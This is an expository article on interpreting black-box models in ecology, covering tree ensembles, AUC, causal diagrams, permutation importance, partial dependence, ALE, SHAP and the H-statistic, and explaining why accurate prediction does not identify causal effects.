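# Recovering ecological mechanisms from black-box models: predictive accuracy and causal explanation

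## Black-box models and causal questions in ecology

A black-box model is a predictive model that is too complicated for a person to follow, even though every number in it can be inspected. Common examples in ecology are random forests, boosted regression trees and neural networks, which can predict where a fish species lives from records of temperature and river flow. The model's input variables are called features, and the rule it learns for turning their values into a prediction is called its fitted function. Many ecologists also want to know why the fish lives where it does, so they use interpretation tools, which are calculations that summarise how a fitted function responds to its features. They treat the results as evidence about which factors matter and which of them act in combination. This inference is contestable because training makes a model good at predicting, and a variable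 can predict an outcome without influencing it.

### How tree ensembles learn from data

*Boosted regression trees for ecological modeling*, an online tutorial from rspatial, uses the short-finned eel as its example. The data cover 1,000 sites, 202 of which had eels, with eleven features for each site. The task is to predict from these features whether a site has eels.

The building block is a decision tree. It divides the sites into two groups by a test on one feature, such as whether summer air temperature exceeds 16 °C. The training algorithm tries many features and thresholds and keeps the test that leaves the two groups most uniform in outcome. It then divides each group in the same way until a stopping rule ends the process. The prediction for a new site is the share of eel sites in the final group it falls into. Small trees are easy to read but predict poorly. Large trees tend to overfit,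 which means they fit random variation in the training data and so predict poorly at new sites.

A random forest gets round this by growing many trees and combining them. *Using a random forest model to predict volume growth of larch, birch*, a study of forests in northern China, describes the procedure in three steps. First, the algorithm draws n observations at random with replacement from a data set of n, so some observations occur several times in the sample and roughly 37% do not occur at all. Second, it grows a tree on that sample, considering only a random subset of the features at each split. Third, after repeating both steps for every tree, it averages their predictions, or, if the outcome is a category, it can use the most common prediction. The random draws make the trees differ, so their errors partly cancel when averaged.

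Boosted regression trees also combine many trees, but the algorithm grows them in sequence and fits each new tree to the errors that the earlier ones have left. Elith, Leathwick and Hastie (2008), in *A working guide to boosted regression trees*, explain the arithmetic with a model of 1,000 trees and a learning rate of 0.005. The learning rate is a number that shrinks every tree's contribution, so the prediction is

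F(x) = 0.005 × [T₁(x) + T₂(x) + … + T₁₀₀₀(x)],

where Tₘ(x) is the output of tree m for a site with feature values x. The trees do not all reduce the error by the same amount, even though the shrinkage is the same for each. For a yes/no outcome such as eel presence, F is on the log-odds scale, and the formula 1/(1 + e^(−F)) converts it to a probability. The eel tutorial starts from a learning rate of 0.01 and trees of five splits each, and it chooses the number of trees by checking predictions on data left out of the fitting.

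A model made of a thousand trees with five splits each has 5,000 splits. Temperature may be used in hundreds of them, at different thresholds and after different earlier splits, so its contribution to the prediction for a site depends on the site's other features. The model has no single slope for temperature like the one a linear regression would give. Pichler and Hartig (2022), in *Machine Learning and Deep Learning*, a review for ecologists, add that such algorithms usually don't provide confidence intervals or p-values. Some rank features by importance, but a ranking doesn't show the direction or shape of a response.

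### What held-out accuracy and AUC measure

A flexible enough model can make its error on the training data arbitrarily low, so that error is nearly useless as a test. Ecologists therefore keep some data out of training and measure how well the model predicts them, which is called held-out accuracy. In cross-validation, they divide the data into parts, train on all parts but one, predict the part left out, and repeat until each part has been left out once. If they also use left-out data to choose settings such as the number of trees, they need a second, outer layer of left-out data to get a fair estimate of accuracy.

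The percentage of correct predictions is a poor measure of a model when one outcome is rare. In the eel data, a model that predicted "no eels" everywhere would be right at 798 of the 1,000 sites, or 79.8%, but would miss every site that has eels. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) avoids this problem by measuring how well the model ranks sites. It is the chance that a randomly chosen site with eels receives a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen site without them, with ties counting as half. The full eel data contain 202 × 798 = 161,196 pairs of one site with eels and one without, and a model with an AUC of 0.85 would rank 85% of them correctly. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so halving every predicted probability would leave it unchanged but make the probabilities badly wrong.

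Both scores apply to new cases that resemble the training data. Pichler and Hartig note that predicting under conditions unlike those in training is as hard for machine learning as for any other approach. An intervention such as a dam or a cull can create such conditions.

### Three questions about one feature

Suppose a random forest predicts tree cover in a savanna from grazing and other features. An ecologist might ask how the model uses grazing. The answer depends on the fitted function, so retraining the model with different settings or features can change it, even though the savanna has stayed the same.

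Whether heavily grazed land tends to have more or fewer trees is a question about association in the data, or in the population of places the data came from. It concerns E[Y | X = x], the mean tree cover Y among places where grazing X happens to equal x.

Causal questions concern the effects of interventions, such as what would happen to tree cover if a manager doubled the herd. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist whose framework much of this literature uses, writes the expected outcome as E[Y | do(X = x)]. Here Y is tree cover, X is herd size, and "do" means that somebody sets X to x instead of observing it. No data set contains the answer directly, because a plot cannot be both grazed and ungrazed at the same time. The state that did not occur is called the counterfactual, and every method of causal inference, including experiments, needs assumptions to infer it.

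Siegel and Dee (2025), in *Foundations and Future Directions for Causal Inference in Ecological Research*, make a related distinction between description, prediction and causal analysis. One of their examples is alpine lakes with introduced fish and native amphibians. Plotting both populations over time describes them. A species distribution model, which predicts where a species can live from the conditions there, can identify lakes likely to suit both groups. To find out whether the fish cause the amphibians to decline, Siegel and Dee propose comparing amphibian trends in lakes with and without introduced fish, before and after the introduction, together with data on nutrients, elevation, depth and other differences between lakes. The three analyses share much of their data, but a good result in one does not answer the other two questions.

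### Causal diagrams

A causal diagram, or directed acyclic graph, makes the assumptions behind a causal answer explicit. Each arrow runs from a cause to something it directly affects, and a missing arrow is a claim that no direct effect exists. A simplified savanna might look like this:

```
rainfall → grazing         grazing → fire
rainfall → fire            grazing → tree cover
rainfall → tree cover      fire → tree cover

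grazing → bird species ← tree cover
```

In a study of how grazing affects tree cover, rainfall is a confounder, a variable that causes both the factor of interest and the outcome. Wetter land feeds more animals and also grows more trees. An ecologist who ignored rainfall could therefore find more trees on grazed land even if grazing killed them. Siegel and Dee stress that the bias from an omitted confounder does not depend on sample size, so surveying more plots would not help.

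Fire is a mediator, a variable through which a cause affects the outcome. Grazing animals eat the grass that fuels fires, and fewer fires let more young trees survive. Comparing only plots with the same fire history would hide that part of the effect of grazing. The number of bird species is a collider, a variable that two others in the diagram cause. Suppose grazing animals and trees each attract birds. Among plots with equally many bird species, those with few grazing animals will then tend to have more trees, so grazing and trees will be negatively associated even if neither affects the other.

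Pearl's backdoor criterion turns these cases into a rule for choosing which variables to adjust for, that is, to hold fixed in the comparison. A backdoor path is any chain of arrows between cause and outcome, whatever their direction, that starts with an arrow pointing into the cause. The chosen variables must close every such path, and none of them may be an effect of the cause. Adjusting for a variable in the middle of a path closes it, except that a collider already closes a path and adjusting for it, or for one of its effects, opens the path again. For grazing there are two backdoor paths, one from rainfall straight to tree cover and one from rainfall through fire to tree cover, and adjusting for rainfall closes both. The causal effect then follows from observed quantities:

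E[tree cover | do(grazing = g)] = Σᵣ E[tree cover | grazing = g, rainfall = r] × P(rainfall = r).

One takes the mean tree cover of plots with grazing level g at each rainfall level, then averages these means, weighting each by how common its rainfall level is. This requires plots with grazing level g at every rainfall level.

A variable's role depends on which effect an ecologist wants to estimate. For the effect of fire on tree cover, grazing is a confounder, so the ecologist has to adjust for it as well as for rainfall. No single set of variables suits every effect in the diagram, which is a problem for the common practice of giving a model every available feature and interpreting them all. *Ecology needs a causal overhaul* lists "throwing all variables into an analysis" among the field's common pitfalls, along with the "Table 2 fallacy", which is reading every coefficient of one regression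 as a causal effect.

A simulation by Pichler and Hartig shows how much a feature's association with an outcome, its use in a predictive model and its causal effect can differ. They generated data in which a feature X raises the outcome Y by 0.5 per unit, while a confounder C lowers Y by 1.5 per unit and raises X by 1.0. They then fitted several models to 20 observations at a time, repeating this 10,000 times. A regression of Y on X alone gave a slope of −1.0, a negative association that arises because places with high X also have high C. Ridge regression, which improves prediction by shrinking coefficients towards zero, gave X a coefficient of −0.32 when both features were included. This coefficient describes how the ridge model uses X, but it has the wrong sign as an estimate of the causal effect. Only an ordinary regression on both X and C recovered the true effect of +0.5.

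The criterion is only as reliable as the diagram. If past land use affects both grazing and trees and nobody recorded it, adjusting for rainfall leaves a confounding path open, and the model's accuracy may not reveal this. The diagram also can't contain loops, but savannas have them, since fire affects tree cover and trees shade out the grass that carries fire. A researcher can handle this by treating each year's values as separate variables, so that this year's fire affects next year's tree cover. Randomised experiments need weaker assumptions, because assigning herds to plots at random breaks any link between rainfall and grazing.

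### What a mechanism adds to a list of causes

An ecologist can establish that rainfall, fire and grazing all affect tree cover, and estimate the size of each effect, without identifying a mechanism. A mechanism consists of the processes, and their organisation, by which causes produce an outcome. For example, cattle eat grass, the remaining grass carries fewer and cooler fires, and more saplings grow tall enough to survive the next fire. *Causal effects verses causal mechanisms* (Grace, Huntington-Klein and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two research traditions. Causal statistics estimates the size of effects, whereas mechanistic work characterises the structures and processes that link a cause to a response.

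Knowing the process helps most when conditions change. If grazing favours trees by removing the grass that fuels fires, that benefit should vanish where the land is too wet to burn, and it should reverse if the animals start to eat saplings. An average effect estimated across many savannas does not show when either change would occur. Broad correlative studies can even hide this dependence on conditions, according to *mechanistic explanations in ecology* (2024), because biological mechanisms act at local scales and may vary across environments.

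A causal diagram with arrows from grazing through fire to trees partly describes a mechanism, but it leaves out how much grass a fire needs or how tall a sapling must be. Including fire as a mediator also doesn't establish how much of grazing's effect on trees passes through it. Estimating that share also requires accounting for whatever affects both fire and trees.

### From prediction towards understanding

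Ecologists took up these models mainly as predictors. When *Random forests for classification in ecology* (2007) appeared, the method was well established in other disciplines but "relatively unknown in ecology". The paper compared the accuracy of random forests and four other classifiers on records of invasive plants in Lava Beds National Monument in California. It also listed a new way of measuring variable importance among the method's advantages, so there was some interest in interpreting the models from the start. Elith and colleagues published their guide to boosted trees a year later. In an analysis of the literature, Pichler and Hartig found that boosted trees became popular with ecologists in the mid-2010s.

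Lucas (2020), in *A translucent box*, wrote that machine learning in ecology had "remained restricted to predicting, rather than understanding, the natural world". Lucas argued that careful examination can make the models informative, and called them translucent boxes rather than black ones. The paper reviews techniques for interpreting a model at the level of the whole system, a single variable or an individual prediction, discusses the limits of each technique, and tries them on mammal litter sizes. Simon, Glaum and Valdovinos (2023), in *Interpreting random forest analysis of ecological models*, aimed to use random forests to explain the ecological mechanisms behind the forests' predictions.

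Researchers still disagree about how much causal knowledge they need before they can interpret a black-box model causally. *Data-driven and interpretable machine-learning modeling to explore the fine-scale environmental determinants*, a study of malaria mosquitoes in rural Burkina Faso, gives two necessary conditions for such an interpretation. The model must predict well, and the researchers must already know something about the system's causal structure. Held-out accuracy can test only the first condition. To learn about causal structure, ecologists need other methods, such as randomised experiments and structural equation modelling. These methods come from separate traditions, which *Best practices for moving from correlation to causation in ecological research* (Correia, Dee and colleagues, 2024) was still trying to connect.

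## How interaction diagnostics are calculated

To interpret a trained model, ecologists change some of the feature values in their data, run the altered rows through the model and compare the predictions. Most interpretation tools work this way. They need only the model's predictions, so the same tool works on a random forest and on a neural network.

Two features have a model interaction when the fitted function is not additive in them, meaning that the effect of changing one feature on the prediction depends on the value of the other. In an example from *Beyond Interaction Scores* (Gao and Sun, 2026), as x₁ rises from 1 to 3, the predictions are 100, 90 and 70 when x₂ is 0, and 120, 110 and 90 when x₂ is 1. Raising x₂ from 0 to 1 adds 20 at every value of x₁, so the features do not interact, even though the effect of x₁ is not linear. If the prediction for x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1 were 130 instead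 of 90, raising x₂ would add 60 when x₁ is 3 but 20 at the other values, so the features would interact.

The tools are easiest to compare on a single fitted function. Suppose a model predicts the number of prey eaten in a plot as F = x₁ × x₂, where x₁ is predator density and x₂ is prey density. The densities vary independently across plots, each with mean m and variance 1. When m is 3, the average prediction is 9.

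### Permutation importance

Permutation importance measures how much worse a model predicts when one feature loses its connection with the outcome. The analyst records the model's error, shuffles the values of one feature among the rows, and records the error again without retraining the model. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, write the score for feature j as

VIⱼ = Σᵢ [L(yᵢ, F(xᵢ with feature j shuffled)) − L(yᵢ, F(xᵢ))],

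where L is the error on one row, such as the squared difference between the outcome yᵢ and the prediction. Leo Breiman, who proposed the measure for random forests in 2001, tested each tree only on the rows that its random sample had left out.

If the predator–prey function is exactly right, shuffling the predator values raises the mean squared error by 2(m² + 1), which is 20 when m is 3. The average effect of predators accounts for 18 of this and their interaction with prey for the other 2, but permutation importance measures only the total. A high value therefore does not show whether a feature interacts with others, or with which ones.

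### Partial dependence and individual curves

Partial dependence is the average prediction when one or more features take chosen values and the rest keep their observed values. To find the partial dependence on predators at a density of 5, the analyst overwrites the predator density in every row with 5, leaves the prey densities alone, and averages the n predictions. Repeating this for a range of densities traces out a curve:

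PDⱼ(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ F(x, the other features of row i).

The analyst calculates the joint partial dependence of two features in the same way, but overwrites both columns. A partial dependence curve also estimates a causal effect under strong assumptions about confounders, but the calculation uses only the model and the feature values.

For the product function, the partial dependence on predators is m × x₁. When the mean m is 3, this is a line with slope 3. When m is 0, the line is flat, though this requires features that can be negative, such as deviations from a long-term average. The prediction still depends on x₁ in almost every row, but it rises with x₁ in half of the rows and falls in the other half, so the effects cancel in the average.

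Individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves show one line for each row. A plot with a prey density of 2 gets a line with slope 2, and one with a density of 5 gets a line with slope 5. The partial dependence curve is the average of these lines. If a feature does not interact with any other, its ICE curves are parallel. *Feature-Function Curvature Analysis* (2025) describes non-parallel curves as a strong indicator of interaction.

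Analysts often colour the curves by a second feature and look for a pattern, because a fan of curves does not identify the interacting feature. The documentation of *hstats*, a package for the statistical language R, includes an example from a model of house prices in Miami. The coloured curves show that a building's age affects the predicted price less near the ocean.

### Accumulated local effects

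Accumulated local effects (ALE) replace the large changes in partial dependence with many small ones. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, begins by cutting the range of a feature into intervals with about equal numbers of rows. For each row in an interval, the model makes two predictions, one with the feature at the interval's upper edge and one with it at the lower edge, while the row's other features stay as they are. The analyst averages the differences within each interval, adds up the averages from the lowest interval to the one that contains x, and subtracts a constant so that the curve has a mean of zero:

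ALEⱼ(x) = Σₖ (average of [F(upper edge of k) − F(lower edge of k)] over the rows in interval k) − constant.

Because each row moves only within its own interval, the model predicts at points close to its training data. Taking differences also removes the effects of other features. If F = x₁ + x₂², for example, the x₂² term is the same in both predictions and cancels, even when x₁ and x₂ are correlated. Averaging the predictions of rows with similar x₁ would mix the two effects.

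For a pair of features, the intervals form a grid of rectangular cells. The analyst calculates

[F(upper, upper) − F(lower, upper)] − [F(upper, lower) − F(lower, lower)]

for every row in a cell, which is zero if the function is additive. After averaging and accumulating these values over the grid, one subtracts the main effects that remain. The product function gives (x₁ − m)(x₂ − m). The method is also cheap. With 50 intervals per feature, Apley calculates that joint partial dependence needs 625 times as many predictions as the corresponding ALE.

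Partial dependence and ALE can give the same function different main effects when features are correlated. Apley's example is the function x₁ × x₂, where both features are standard normal with correlation ρ. The partial dependence on x₁ is flat, but the ALE curve is the parabola (ρ/2)(x₁² − 1). (The paper omits the factor of one half, but its own definition implies it.) If ρ is positive, x₂ tends to have the same sign as x₁, so raising x₁ tends to raise the prediction when x₁ is positive and lower it when x₁ is negative. Apley considers the choice between the two curves largely academic, because nobody should interpret a main effect on its own when the interaction is strong.

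### SHAP values and SHAP interaction values

A SHAP value is a feature's share of one prediction, or more exactly of the difference between that prediction and the average one. The name stands for Shapley additive explanations, after a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a payout among players. Let v(S) be the average prediction when the features in the set S have the values of the row in question and the rest take values from the data. The SHAP value of feature j, out of d features, is

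φⱼ = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S with j) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain j. In effect, the rule reveals the features in every possible order, records how much the prediction changes when j enters, and averages over the orders.

In a plot with 5 predators and 4 prey, the product function predicts 20, which is 11 above the average prediction of 9. Revealing the predator count first raises the prediction from 9 to 15, and revealing the prey count then raises it to 20. In the other order, the prey count raises it from 9 to 12 and the predator count raises it to 20. The predator count contributes 6 in one order and 8 in the other, so its SHAP value is the average, 7. The prey count contributes 5 and 3, so its SHAP value is 4, and the two values add up to 11.

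Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, list four properties that only this rule has:

- The values add up to the full difference from the average (efficiency).
- Features with identical contributions get equal values (symmetry).
- A feature that never changes v gets zero (the null player property).
- The values for a weighted sum of two games are the weighted sums of their values (linearity).

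To rank features over a whole data set, analysts usually average the absolute SHAP values.

SHAP interaction values separate the joint effect of two features from their individual effects. In the example, the interaction is 20 − 15 − 12 + 9 = 2, and each feature receives half. The predators' SHAP value of 7 is therefore a main effect of 6 plus 1 from the interaction, and the prey's value of 4 is a main effect of 3 plus 1. With more than two features, the method averages the same four-term difference over sets of the remaining features. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) notes that the calculation can be exact for tree ensembles. Ordinary SHAP values include these interaction shares without showing them separately. Oh (2026), in *Beyond feature attribution*, criticises this because users may conclude that the model treats each feature independently.

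Unlike most summary scores, a SHAP interaction value has a sign, but the sign is easy to misread. With 5 predators and 2 prey, the interaction is 10 − 15 − 6 + 9 = −2. The fitted function is still the same product, and the value is negative only because predators are above their average and prey are below theirs. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* points out that a negative value also does not show whether two features substitute for each other or one switches the other off.

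The definition of v(S) matters when features are correlated. The original version of SHAP averaged over rows with values similar to those of the explained row for the features in S. Whitehouse and colleagues report that the most common software now draws the other features independently of those in S. The original version can credit a feature that the model never uses if it is correlated with one that the model does use. The newer version avoids this but can combine values that never occur together.

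### The H-statistic

If two features do not interact, their joint partial dependence is the sum of their separate partial dependences. Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, turned this fact into a measure of interaction. Their H-statistic uses centred functions, so one first subtracts from every partial dependence its mean over the data. For features j and k,

H²ⱼₖ = Σᵢ [PDⱼₖ(xᵢⱼ, xᵢₖ) − PDⱼ(xᵢⱼ) − PDₖ(xᵢₖ)]² / Σᵢ PDⱼₖ(xᵢⱼ, xᵢₖ)².

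The sums run over the rows of the data. The numerator measures how much the joint effect differs from the sum of the two separate effects, and the denominator measures the total variation of the joint effect. The ratio is the share of the joint effect's variation that the separate effects do not explain, and it is 0 when the pair is additive.

A one-against-all version tests whether a feature interacts with anything:

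H²ⱼ = Σᵢ [F(xᵢ) − PDⱼ(xᵢⱼ) − PD₋ⱼ(xᵢ,₋ⱼ)]² / Σᵢ F(xᵢ)².

Here F is the centred prediction and PD₋ⱼ is the joint partial dependence on every feature except j. The one-against-all values all have the same denominator, so they can be compared across features, whereas each pairwise value has its own. Friedman and Popescu calculate the one-against-all values first, then the pairwise values for features that score high. They also define a three-way version, which subtracts all pairwise and single effects from the joint effect of three features.

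Papers and software differ in whether they report H² or its square root, H, and an H of 0.3 is an H² of only 0.09. The *hstats* package gives H² unless the user asks for the root. Friedman and Popescu define H², but their bar charts show H minus the value expected without interaction. *A Next-Generation Snow Albedo Parameterization for Climate Modeling using Constrained Machine Learning* (2026) lists H values of up to 0.18 for its six pairs of features, which is about 3% after squaring. It describes H² as a share of the prediction's variance, but pairwise H² is a share of the variance in the two features' joint effect.

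Exact calculation is slow because one pair of features can take 2n² predictions for n rows of data, according to the textbook chapter *Feature Interaction*. Packages therefore usually work with a sample of the data. *hstats* uses 500 rows by default, which means up to 500,000 predictions per pair, and the estimates can still change noticeably from one sample to another.

H has no fixed threshold that marks an interaction as real, so Friedman and Popescu estimate the values that chance would produce. They fit a model without interactions, generate artificial outcomes from it, retrain the full model on those outcomes and calculate H again. Repeating this many times gives a reference distribution. Gao and Sun calculate that using ranks in this procedure to confirm three interactions among the 1,225 pairs of 50 features would take about 63,000 retrainings, or five days on their hardware.

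### One product, many values of H²

The product function shows how much H² depends on the data. Write u₁ = x₁ − m and u₂ = x₂ − m for the deviations from the mean. The centred joint effect is then

x₁x₂ − m² = m·u₁ + m·u₂ + u₁u₂.

The first two terms are the centred partial dependences on each feature, so the numerator of H² is the variance of u₁u₂, which is 1. The three terms are uncorrelated, with variances m², m² and 1, so the denominator is 1 + 2m². Hence

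H² = 1/(1 + 2m²).

| Mean of each feature, m | H² | H | Size of the interaction in units of the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.07 | 1 |

The same multiplication accounts for all of the joint effect when the mean is 0 and about 5% of it when the mean is 3. If the features have standard deviation σ instead of 1, the formula becomes 1/(1 + 2m²/σ²), so the result depends on the mean relative to the spread. An ecologist studying a feeding process in plots where densities vary widely could find a strong interaction, while another studying the same process in plots where densities are uniformly high could find a negligible one. The choice of units doesn't explain this difference, because measuring a feature from a different zero point would change the formula of the fitted function to match and leave H² unchanged.

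The last column of the table is the square root of the mean squared numerator, which *hstats* provides as an unnormalised alternative to H. It depends on the spread of the data but not on m. Halving both standard deviations would reduce it to a quarter of its value.

Changing the response scale can remove the interaction without changing how predators and prey combine. If both features are positive and the model predicts the logarithm of prey eaten, the fitted function is log x₁ + log x₂. This function is additive, so H², its unnormalised version and every SHAP interaction value are exactly 0.

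Yes/no outcomes raise the same problem, because a boosted model of eel presence adds up its trees on the log-odds scale. Suppose a site has log-odds of −4, and warm water and slow flow each add 2 with no interaction. The probability of presence is then 0.02 with neither, 0.12 with one and 0.50 with both. Each factor alone adds 0.10, but together they add 0.48, so a strong interaction appears on the probability scale. An interaction score therefore means little unless its scale is stated. *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models* (2021) calculates H on the log-odds scale for yes/no outcomes. *Leveraging advances in machine learning for the robust classification and interpretation* (Appaw, Fountain-Jones and Charleston, 2025) uses SHAP and H together to study how models classify networks, and says that SHAP output is also typically in log-odds.

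### What H leaves out

Squaring removes the sign of an interaction, so x₁x₂ and −x₁x₂ have the same H² even though the two features reinforce each other in the first function and counteract each other in the second. H also does not capture the shape of an interaction. It can be the same for a smooth product and for a threshold beyond which a second factor suddenly matters. *VINE* (2019) adds that such scores do not show where in a feature's range the interaction is strong. Researchers therefore also need to plot the joint effect.

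The pairwise formula is symmetric in j and k, so a high value for grazing and fire does not show whether grazing alters the effect of fire or the reverse. It also does not show whether either one causes the outcome. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2024) notes that there is no agreed threshold for a strong interaction.

### Weak joint effects can score high

Because H² is a ratio, it can be large even when its numerator and denominator are both tiny. Gao and Sun construct an example with four independent features that each equal −1 or 1. The true function is 10x₁ + x₁x₂, and the fitted function adds a small error, ε·x₃x₄. For x₁ and x₂, the pair that truly interacts, the interaction has variance 1 and the main effect of x₁ has variance 100, so H² is 1/101. The joint effect of x₃ and x₄ is entirely interaction, so its H² is 1 for any nonzero ε. H² would therefore still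 rank the wrong pair first even if more training data could shrink the error almost to zero.

Gao and Sun trained boosted trees on data from twelve functions with known interactions, using 10,000 rows and 32 random repeats for each function. They then measured what share of the true pairs ranked in the top 15. Ranking by H² found 48%. On the same models, ranking by the numerator alone found 88%, and a ranking based on SHAP values for trees found 87%. In a subset of runs they examined more closely, 88% of the false pairs in the H² top 15 combined two irrelevant features. *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018) had already reported a boosted model for which H missed the true interaction and gave the highest scores to pairs absent from the true function.

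Friedman and Popescu anticipated part of this problem, warning that an interaction can be statistically clear without much influence on the predictions. To measure influence, they suggested dividing by the variance of the whole prediction. The choice of measure also affects rankings on real data. *Tree-like Pairwise Interaction Networks* (2025) compared H² with the improvement in out-of-sample error from adding each interaction to an additive model. The same interactions ranked highest on both measures, but in a different order.

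Noise remains a problem even after the denominator is dropped. Gao and Sun trained two models on different parts of a French car insurance data set and checked whether the second reproduced the interactions in the first. The second model reproduced 78% of the pattern of the strongest interaction, between a car's age and its brand. It reproduced only 3% of the pattern of the fifth strongest, between age and region, so that interaction was mostly a product of the particular rows in the training data. Comparing two models this way took about four minutes for 1,225 pairs of variables, whereas ranks would require five days of retraining.

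### Correlated features and impossible combinations

Partial dependence sets a feature to the same value in every row, even where that value is implausible given the row's other features. In a model with elevation and temperature, it assigns lowland temperatures to sites at 3,000 metres and includes the predictions for those sites in the average. Permutation importance creates similarly implausible rows by shuffling a feature's values. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a model that includes sex and pregnancy as features, where permutation importance tests the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

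Shuffling one of two correlated features creates combinations that are missing from the training data, so the model's predictions there depend on how the algorithm extrapolates. Hooker and Mentch show this with a random forest trained on 200 points. The outcome is x₁ plus noise, and x₂ has no effect, but the two features have a correlation of 0.9. The data lie along a diagonal, and shuffling x₂ moves many points into the empty corners. In an empty corner, a tree predicts the average outcome of training points from one end of the diagonal or the other, depending on which feature it happened to split. Shuffling x₂ therefore changes many predictions, which makes x₂ appear to matter.

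They also simulated an outcome with ten features and known coefficients. Two features with a correlation of 0.9 had the same coefficient as three uncorrelated ones. Random forests and neural networks ranked the correlated pair above those three, and often above a feature with a coefficient 1.2 times as large. Linear regression ranked them correctly because its linear fit extrapolated correctly in this case. The distortion thus required both correlated features and a flexible model, a common combination in ecology.

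Partial dependence curves can be misleading even when the model predicts accurately. Apley trained neural networks on 200 noisy observations of x₁ + x₂², with the two features lying close to a diagonal, and repeated this 50 times. In cross-validation, the networks explained between 96.5% and 97.5% of the variance, close to the theoretical limit of 97.2%. Many of the partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be useful, while the ALE curves stayed close to the truth every time. Cross-validation tests a model on rows from the same diagonal, so it doesn't measure accuracy in the empty corners.

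H is also subject to these errors because it is calculated from partial dependences. *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models* warns that biased partial dependence inflates H, and the *hstats* documentation says that H² can exceed 1 in extreme cases. SHAP values have the same weakness when the software draws features independently.

The remedies change both what is measured and how it is calculated. Hooker and Mentch recommend shuffling a feature only among rows with similar values of the other features, or retraining the model without it. Both methods lower the importance of correlated features, since one can substitute for another, so a feature with a large coefficient may look unimportant. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, propose three more methods, including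 a restricted form of ALE. ALE needs a definition of which rows are close to each other, which is hard to give for categories such as habitat type.

Correlation between features can also lead a model to learn a false interaction, which even a perfect diagnostic would then report. Friedman and Popescu explain that if an outcome follows a curve in one feature, a model can approximate the curve by combining that feature with a correlated one. A very accurate model can therefore contain strong interactions that are absent from the process that generated the data. Gao and Sun tested a related case with one true interacting pair and a noisy copy of each of its features, correlated at 0.9 with the original. With boosted trees, their method reported the true pair and two false pairs involving the copies in 19 of 20 runs. With a neural network, it reported only the true pair in 56 of 60 runs. Retraining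 the boosted trees on new rows did not expose the false pairs, because the retrained model had learned them too.

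## Why accurate prediction does not identify causes

Better interpretation tools would solve only part of the problem. Even with unlimited data, the most accurate model possible and a tool that described that model perfectly, an ecologist would know how the outcome varies with the features in places like those sampled, but not what would happen if somebody changed one of the features.

### A good predictor need not be a cause

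Suppose plant growth Y equals soil moisture X₁ plus random noise. Moss cover X₂ has no effect on moisture or growth, but it correlates with moisture at 0.9 because moss thrives in wet places. Moisture and moss cover are both normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The best prediction of growth from moss alone is 0.9·X₂, which has a variance of 0.9² = 0.81, so moss captures 81% of the variance that moisture explains, but removing the moss would leave growth unchanged. Formally, E[Y | X₂ = x] is 0.9x, but E[Y | do(X₂ = x)], the expected growth when an intervention sets moss cover to x, is 0 for every x.

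If the ecologist can measure moisture exactly, adding it to the model solves this problem. With enough data, the best predictor then gives moss no weight. But suppose the moisture readings come from a sensor that, like moss, correlates with true moisture at 0.9, and its errors are unrelated to moss. If both features are on the same scale, the best predictor gives each a weight of about 0.50, because each adds information the other lacks. More data would only make the estimate of moss's misleading weight more precise.

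A feature can also predict well because it is an effect of the outcome. *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* (Zhao and Hastie, 2019) gives the example of students whose grades depend on how long they study. A teacher can use grades to estimate hours of study, but giving a student extra points would not change how long the student had studied.

In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues simulated 10,000 customers of a subscription service and trained boosted trees to predict who would renew. Advertising spending had no effect on renewal in the simulation, but it ranked among the top three features by SHAP value. Spending depended on how much customers used the product and how recently it had been upgraded, both of which affected renewal. The model could therefore use spending as a summary of these two causes, even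 though both were among its features.

Discounts slightly increased renewals in the simulation, but the model's SHAP values associated larger discounts with fewer renewals. This happened because customers with little need for the product received larger discounts and were also less likely to renew, and the model's features did not include need. The model did recover the effect of the regional economy, which the simulation generated independently of everything else.

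### Different causes can produce identical data

Suppose an ecologist wants to predict earthworm abundance from shrub cover and soil moisture. Shrubs might shade the soil and keep it moist, which benefits earthworms. Earthworms might instead loosen the soil so that it holds more water, which benefits shrubs. Or moisture might simply benefit both. If every arrow is a linear effect of 0.8 standard deviations and the noise is normal, the three diagrams produce exactly the same distribution of data. Moisture correlates with each of the other variables at 0.8, and shrubs correlate with earthworms at 0.64. The best predictor of earthworm abundance is 0.8 × moisture in all three cases, but the effects of interventions differ:

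| Causal diagram | Effect on earthworms of raising shrub cover by 1 | Effect on earthworms of raising moisture by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| shrubs → moisture → earthworms | 0.64 | 0.8 |
| shrubs ← moisture → earthworms | 0 | 0.8 |
| shrubs ← moisture ← earthworms | 0 | 0 |

Even in the first diagram, where planting shrubs would help earthworms, the best predictor does not use shrubs, because moisture already carries all the information they provide. A feature's importance therefore does not show whether it has an effect, and even a feature with no importance can be a cause.

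Diagrams that imply the same conditional independences, such as these three, are called Markov equivalent. Observational data can still rule out some other diagrams. If shrubs and earthworms both affected moisture but had no other connection, they would be uncorrelated, which would contradict the correlation of 0.64. Causal discovery algorithms use such patterns to infer arrows. The philosopher Stefan Buijsman reviews these algorithms in *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning* and explains that those based on independence tests can at best narrow the answer to a set of equivalent diagrams. Narrowing it that far requires correct test results and no unmeasured confounders.

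Other algorithms score whole diagrams by how well they fit the data and always return a complete diagram, which may be wrong. Buijsman describes a method based on neural networks that found one true arrow in 54 of 100 runs, reversed it in 35, and included one false arrow in 95. Knowledge from outside the data can be more decisive. An experiment that added water to some plots would distinguish the third diagram from the other two, and planting shrubs would distinguish the first from the second.

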